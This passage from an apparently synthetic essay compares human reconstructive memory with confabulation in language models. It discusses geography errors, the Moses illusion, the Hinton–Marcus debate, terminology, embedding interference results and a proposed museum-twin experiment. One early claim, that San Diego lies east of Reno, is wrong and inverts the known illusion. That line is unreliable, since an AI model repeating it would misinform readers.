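Neisser's memory of learning about Pearl Harbor included a living room, a radio and a rush upstairs. A model has no comparable memory of learning that the Colosseum is in Italy. The experiments on sources showed that training usually leaves no usable record of which document said what. The fourth prediction therefore loses much of its basis. Models confuse sources, but they cannot judge where a fact came from by how vivid the memory is or whether it includes a time and place.

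The lack of episodes also affects the first prediction. In most human studies, semantic memory fills gaps in episodic memory. *A Toaster in the Bathroom* (Zoellner, Heinen et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who cannot remember last Wednesday's breakfast and names what they usually eat. In a model, both the particular fact and the general knowledge that fills in for it are more like semantic memory. The experiments by Bartlett, Loftus and Palmer, and Brewer and Treyens all tested memory for something people had read or seen on one occasion, so they are an imperfect comparison for models.

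Mistakes about general knowledge are a fairer comparison. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, because California is mostly west of Nevada. San Diego is further east. People who have not learned the exact positions of the two cities fill the gap with what is typical of their states. This fits the first prediction, even though no episode is being recalled, and it closely resembles the mistake a model makes when it names a likely country for an obscure building.

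When people have a stored answer to repeat, they can make the same kind of mistake that models make on altered riddles. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", even though they knew that Noah had the ark. The wrong name was in the question, but the familiar story still determined their answer.

Studies of the feeling of knowing and of words on the tip of the tongue also concern general knowledge, so they are a fair basis for testing the sixth prediction. The seventh has less support from studies of general knowledge. *Semantic relatedness and the efficacy of retrieval practice* (2026) notes that psychologists mainly regard the testing effect as a feature of episodic memory, though many have also studied the role of semantic memory in it.

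### What decides which things are remembered

People's goals affect what they remember, as in the experiment in which people read about a house from the perspective of a burglar or a buyer. Emotion also affects memory. In *Perceptual Richness of Retrieval Cues Enhances Memory* (2026), people generally recognized emotional pictures better than neutral ones. *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories* (Schwabe and Wolf, 2009) found that learning a story just after recalling personal experiences impaired later memory for neutral experiences but not for emotional ones. However, some replications of similar experiments have failed, which is a reason for caution.

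Other people also influence our memories by asking questions, as in Loftus and Palmer's study, and by listening to our stories. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* reports that when people repeatedly recalled events from their lives, they recalled them faster and their accounts became more consistent and more detailed. Someone who has told a story many times may therefore sound more reliable without being more accurate.

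What a model remembers depends on how often something appears in the training text and how much learning it improves the model's predictions. This is why models can recite software licences, which few people would bother to learn. Human interests still affect a model's memory indirectly, because people write more about things they care about. A model may therefore know a great deal about Pearl Harbor, even though the event has no personal meaning for it.

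What is typical in text can also differ from what is typical in the world. Few people would mention that an office has a floor, but many would mention a skull on the shelf. A test of the first prediction should therefore compare a model's errors with what that model treats as likely, not with what people expect. Researchers could measure what the model treats as likely by asking it about invented subjects.

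Later training changes how a model uses what it has learned. Its confident tone may reflect what the people rating its answers preferred more than the strength of a memory trace, which complicates tests of the sixth prediction. People also adapt their answers to instructions, as in Gauld and Stephenson's study. To separate memory from style, a researcher would need to measure a model's confidence on the same facts before and after this training.

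## Do similar errors show a similar mechanism?

People and language models both fill gaps with typical answers and confuse items that resemble each other. Researchers disagree about what this similarity means, partly because some make stronger claims than others.

The most modest claim is that people and models make the same errors. To test it, researchers have to give both the same task and check that their error rates rise and fall under the same conditions. The material should be new, because a model's training data may describe the mistakes people make on well-known tests.

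A stronger claim is that people and models carry out the same abstract computation, such as weighing evidence against prior expectations. To support it, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the expectations separately and show that the same formula predicts both people's and models' answers.

The strongest claim is that people and language models use the same mechanism, with corresponding parts doing the same job. Matching answers can't establish this, because different mechanisms can produce the same answer, as when a person with an abacus and a pocket calculator do the same sum. Researchers have to disturb parts of the model and find comparable evidence in people, for example from brain injuries. Because neurons differ from matrix multiplications, anyone who makes this claim also has to say which parts correspond.

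Similar errors can have different causes, as speech recognition shows. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text, sometimes inserts words that nobody said, especially when the speech is unclear or absent. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of these insertions contain explicit harm, such as violence or offensive stereotypes. The voices that people hallucinate are also often abusive or threatening, and hearing loss makes such voices more likely. But Whisper's violent words come from patterns in its training data, whereas people who hear voices may be failing to recognize their own inner speech.

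De Boer and colleagues conclude that people and models confabulate in similar ways but through fundamentally different mechanisms, although they see a shared logic of prediction under uncertainty. One of their examples is *temperature*, a number that the software divides the logits by before applying softmax. With logits of 5 for Italy, 3 for France and 1 for Spain, a temperature of 2 lowers Italy's probability from 87% to 67%, so the model gives the other answers more often. Dopamine may similarly affect how readily the brain mistakes noise for a signal, but it acts through several types of receptor and differently in different brain regions, whereas temperature is a single number.

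### Arguments for a shared cause

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for work on neural networks, thinks the resemblance extends to the mechanism. He explained his view in StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast episode transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). In his account, experience changes the strengths of connections in a network, and both people and chatbots remember by using those connections to construct something plausible, not by retrieving a stored file of each event. Some details will be right and others wrong, and people may be equally confident of both. Hinton concludes that confabulation makes chatbots "much more like people, not less like people".

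The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had his own false memory of a baseball game, studied the testimony of John Dean. Dean was a White House lawyer who testified under oath about meetings with President Nixon, not knowing that tapes of them existed. He attributed statements to the wrong people and placed people in meetings they had not attended, but he was right about the cover-up as a whole.

Hinton also gives a reason for the similar errors. If many memories share the same connections, there is no separate record to replay. But almost any neural network, even one that only recognizes birds, stores what it learns in connection strengths, so we can infer little from this shared feature about how recall works. In the same interview, Hinton says we don't know how the brain determines which connections to strengthen. He also says chatbots don't store strings of words. This is true in the sense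 that the weights contain no text files, but some models can recite most of a novel.

Barman and colleagues, who found false memories in an embedding model, write that their results "are not an analogy". They argue that brains and machines share a computation, and that both fail because they have too few dimensions to keep similar items apart. If so, what each is made of would not matter, and nobody would need to match neurons with parts of a transformer.

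A vector may have many dimensions but vary mostly along a few of them, so Barman and colleagues calculate an effective number:

effective dimensions = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one direction. Ten directions with equal variance give 10 effective dimensions, while one direction with nearly all the variance gives about 1. Three embedding models with 384 to 1,024 dimensions had only about 16 effective dimensions. Estimates for the cortex range from 100 to 500, which Barman and colleagues consider low enough for memories to interfere with one another.

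Their results make this doubtful. The forgetting exponent b is about 0.5 in people. In their main test of interference, it reached only 0.16 with vectors reduced to 64 dimensions, at most 0.02 with 128, and less than 0.004 with 256 or more. A brain with 100 to 500 dimensions should therefore forget very little through this kind of interference.

The number of effective dimensions does not explain the results well either. BGE-large barely forgot anything when it used all 1,024 of its dimensions, although it had only about 16 effective ones. MiniLM, a smaller model, also had about 16 effective dimensions but forgot faster than people do, with a b of 0.68. Barman and colleagues call the link to the brain a plausibility argument. They also tested retrieval by similarity rather than a model that writes answers.

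### Marcus's reply

In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that human and model errors have different causes. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think or suffer from a disorder. A language model produces every statement, true or false, by predicting which words are likely in a context. Marcus says that even perfect training data would not prevent errors, because the process that lets a model generalize also produces its false statements.

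According to reconstructive theory, true and false human memories also come from the same process, and the errors are a side effect of using general knowledge. Marcus himself calls the model's process "reconstructive".

The main disagreement is about whether language models check facts. Researchers have found internal signals that respond to unfamiliar names and make models decline to answer, so Marcus goes too far when he says that models never check facts and cannot tell truth from falsehood. But those signals track familiarity more than truth, as Claude's wrong answer about Andrej Karpathy showed.

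In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus reports that ChatGPT said he had a pet chicken named Henrietta. He has never met a person who made up something so outlandish, except as a joke. He suspects that the model mixed him up with Gary Oswalt, the illustrator of a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*.

If that guess is right, the error looks like a memory conjunction error. But most people would never make this particular error, because they would realize they knew nothing about Marcus's pets. So the difference may lie in the decision to answer rather than in how the answer was produced. Some patients with brain damage, such as H.W., give such answers when this check fails.

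Marcus also points out that many different mechanisms can cause the same error. This is the main weakness in any argument from resemblance, but it does not show that the mechanisms differ here. Two systems could also retrieve information in the same way and make different errors because they have stored different information or check their answers differently.

### Is "confabulation" a better word?

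Hinton proposes replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", as do Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*. A hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside cause, and language models have no sensory experiences. "Confabulation" fits their errors better because it involves mistaken reconstructions shaped by knowledge, expectations and context. Smith and colleagues admit that fewer people know this word.

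However, they then liken a language model to the brain's left hemisphere without the right hemisphere to provide context, and suggest that human oversight can fill the right hemisphere's role. This may be a useful way to think about oversight, but the fact that "confabulation" describes the errors well is not evidence that a model is organized like a left hemisphere.

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both words. They argue that a metaphor fails if the two things are not similar enough, if their parts cannot be matched, or if the thing used for comparison is unclear. "Confabulation" is unclear because researchers use it for several phenomena. Limiting it to memory makes it clearer, but a person who confabulates in this sense seems to remember an event from their own past, and chatbots have no such past. Other philosophers proposed "bullshitting"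 because chatbots are indifferent to the truth. Pantsar and Fabry reject this word too, arguing that a chatbot has no agenda. They prefer plain terms such as "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect".

Their objection counts against comparing a chatbot's wrong answer with Neisser's memory of the baseball game. It has less force against comparing the answer with errors of general knowledge, such as placing San Diego west of Reno, which involve no personal past. Plain terms such as "inaccurate" can also hide differences that matter. A model may give an inaccurate answer by repeating a mistake from its training data or by inventing a coauthor, but only the invention fills a gap. De Boer and colleagues likewise do not count repeated mistakes as confabulation.

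Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, defend the word for another reason. People often turn incomplete information into a coherent story, and Sui and colleagues think models' fabrications reflect a similar and sometimes valuable tendency. They used a classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each text in three collections of dialogue resembled a story.

| Collection | Who wrote the responses | Fabricated | Truthful |
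|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT (fabricated responses) | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The difference was clear in the collection written by people but very small in the one with ChatGPT's fabrications. The "truthful" group in FaithDial also included generic and uncooperative replies, which would read less like stories anyway. More story-like responses were also more coherent on average, but the relationship was extremely weak (pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means no predictive value). These results are poor evidence that language models share a human urge to tell stories.

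### What would a text predictor do anyway?

The most serious objection to using memory theory is that it may be unnecessary. Any system that learns to predict text should give typical answers when it has little evidence. Suppose that a model knows nothing about a particular building, and that 70% of such buildings are in Italy and 30% are in France. The average loss, which training reduces, is

loss = −Σ q log p

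Here q is each country's true share and p is the probability the model gives it. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives each country 50%, 0.76 if it gives Italy 90% and France 10%, and 0.61, the lowest possible, if its probabilities match the true shares. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true shares, and its most likely answer about an unknown building becomes Italy. If the model has some evidence about the building, Bayes' rule determines how far its answer should move from the typical one.

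This account explains the first two predictions of reconstructive memory theory without mentioning memory. The formula for remembering the size of an apple also comes from Bayes' rule, so the two accounts describe largely the same computation. Memory theory adds that the answer arises by combining a trace of the particular item with separate general knowledge. Researchers cannot tell from typical errors whether that is true, however many they collect.

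Other evidence is mixed. The reversal curse, in which models recall a fact in only one direction, fits the statistical account better, since people mostly don't have this problem. The errors on altered riddles also fit it better, because no trace had faded. But GPT-4.1's errors with pairs of nonsense names look more like interference between memories, because those names had no typical partners.

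The statistical account is hard to test unless we define it strictly. Almost any result would fit the claim that training to predict text causes the errors. A testable version would be that wrong answers depend only on how often each answer appears with questions of that kind.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Researchers could train a model from scratch on text about invented museums, each with a country, a founder, a speciality and an opening year. The museums would be divided equally among four countries, and a museum's founder and speciality would not help predict its country. Some museums would have a twin with the same founder and speciality but a different country and opening year. The researchers would vary how often each museum appeared in the text, but keep the overall frequency of each country equal.

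They would then ask the model about each museum by name. The three wrong countries for each museum are equally common, so if only overall frequency matters, the twin's country should make up about a third of the errors. A much larger share, such as 60%, would mean that the twin interferes with recall.

| Test | If only frequency matters | If similar traces interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers that name the twin's country | About one third | More than one third |
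| Effect of mentioning the twin more often in training | None | More errors that name its country |
| Wrong country and wrong year both from the twin | No more often than chance | More often than chance |

For the last test, the researchers should ask about the country and the year in separate conversations, so that one wrong answer cannot influence the other. If the model gave the twin's country 20% of the time and the twin's year 10% of the time, independent errors would coincide 2% of the time. The comparison should use museums that appeared equally often, because poorly learned museums would produce more errors of both kinds.

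If twins did interfere, frequency alone could not explain the errors. People and models might still not share a mechanism, since a network with limited capacity could confuse similar museums for different reasons than people do. To test this, people could learn the same museums over several days and take the same tests. If their errors depended on the twins in the same way as the model's, this would support a shared computation.

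To test for a shared mechanism, researchers would also have to find where the confusion happens. In the model, they could replace the vector for a museum's name with the one from a version trained without the twin, and see whether the model then gives the right country. If it does, the stored information about the two museums was probably mixed before the model selected an answer. In people, recordings from the hippocampus could show whether the twin's details become active before the person answers. A match would support only the claim that both systems confuse similar items at a corresponding step.
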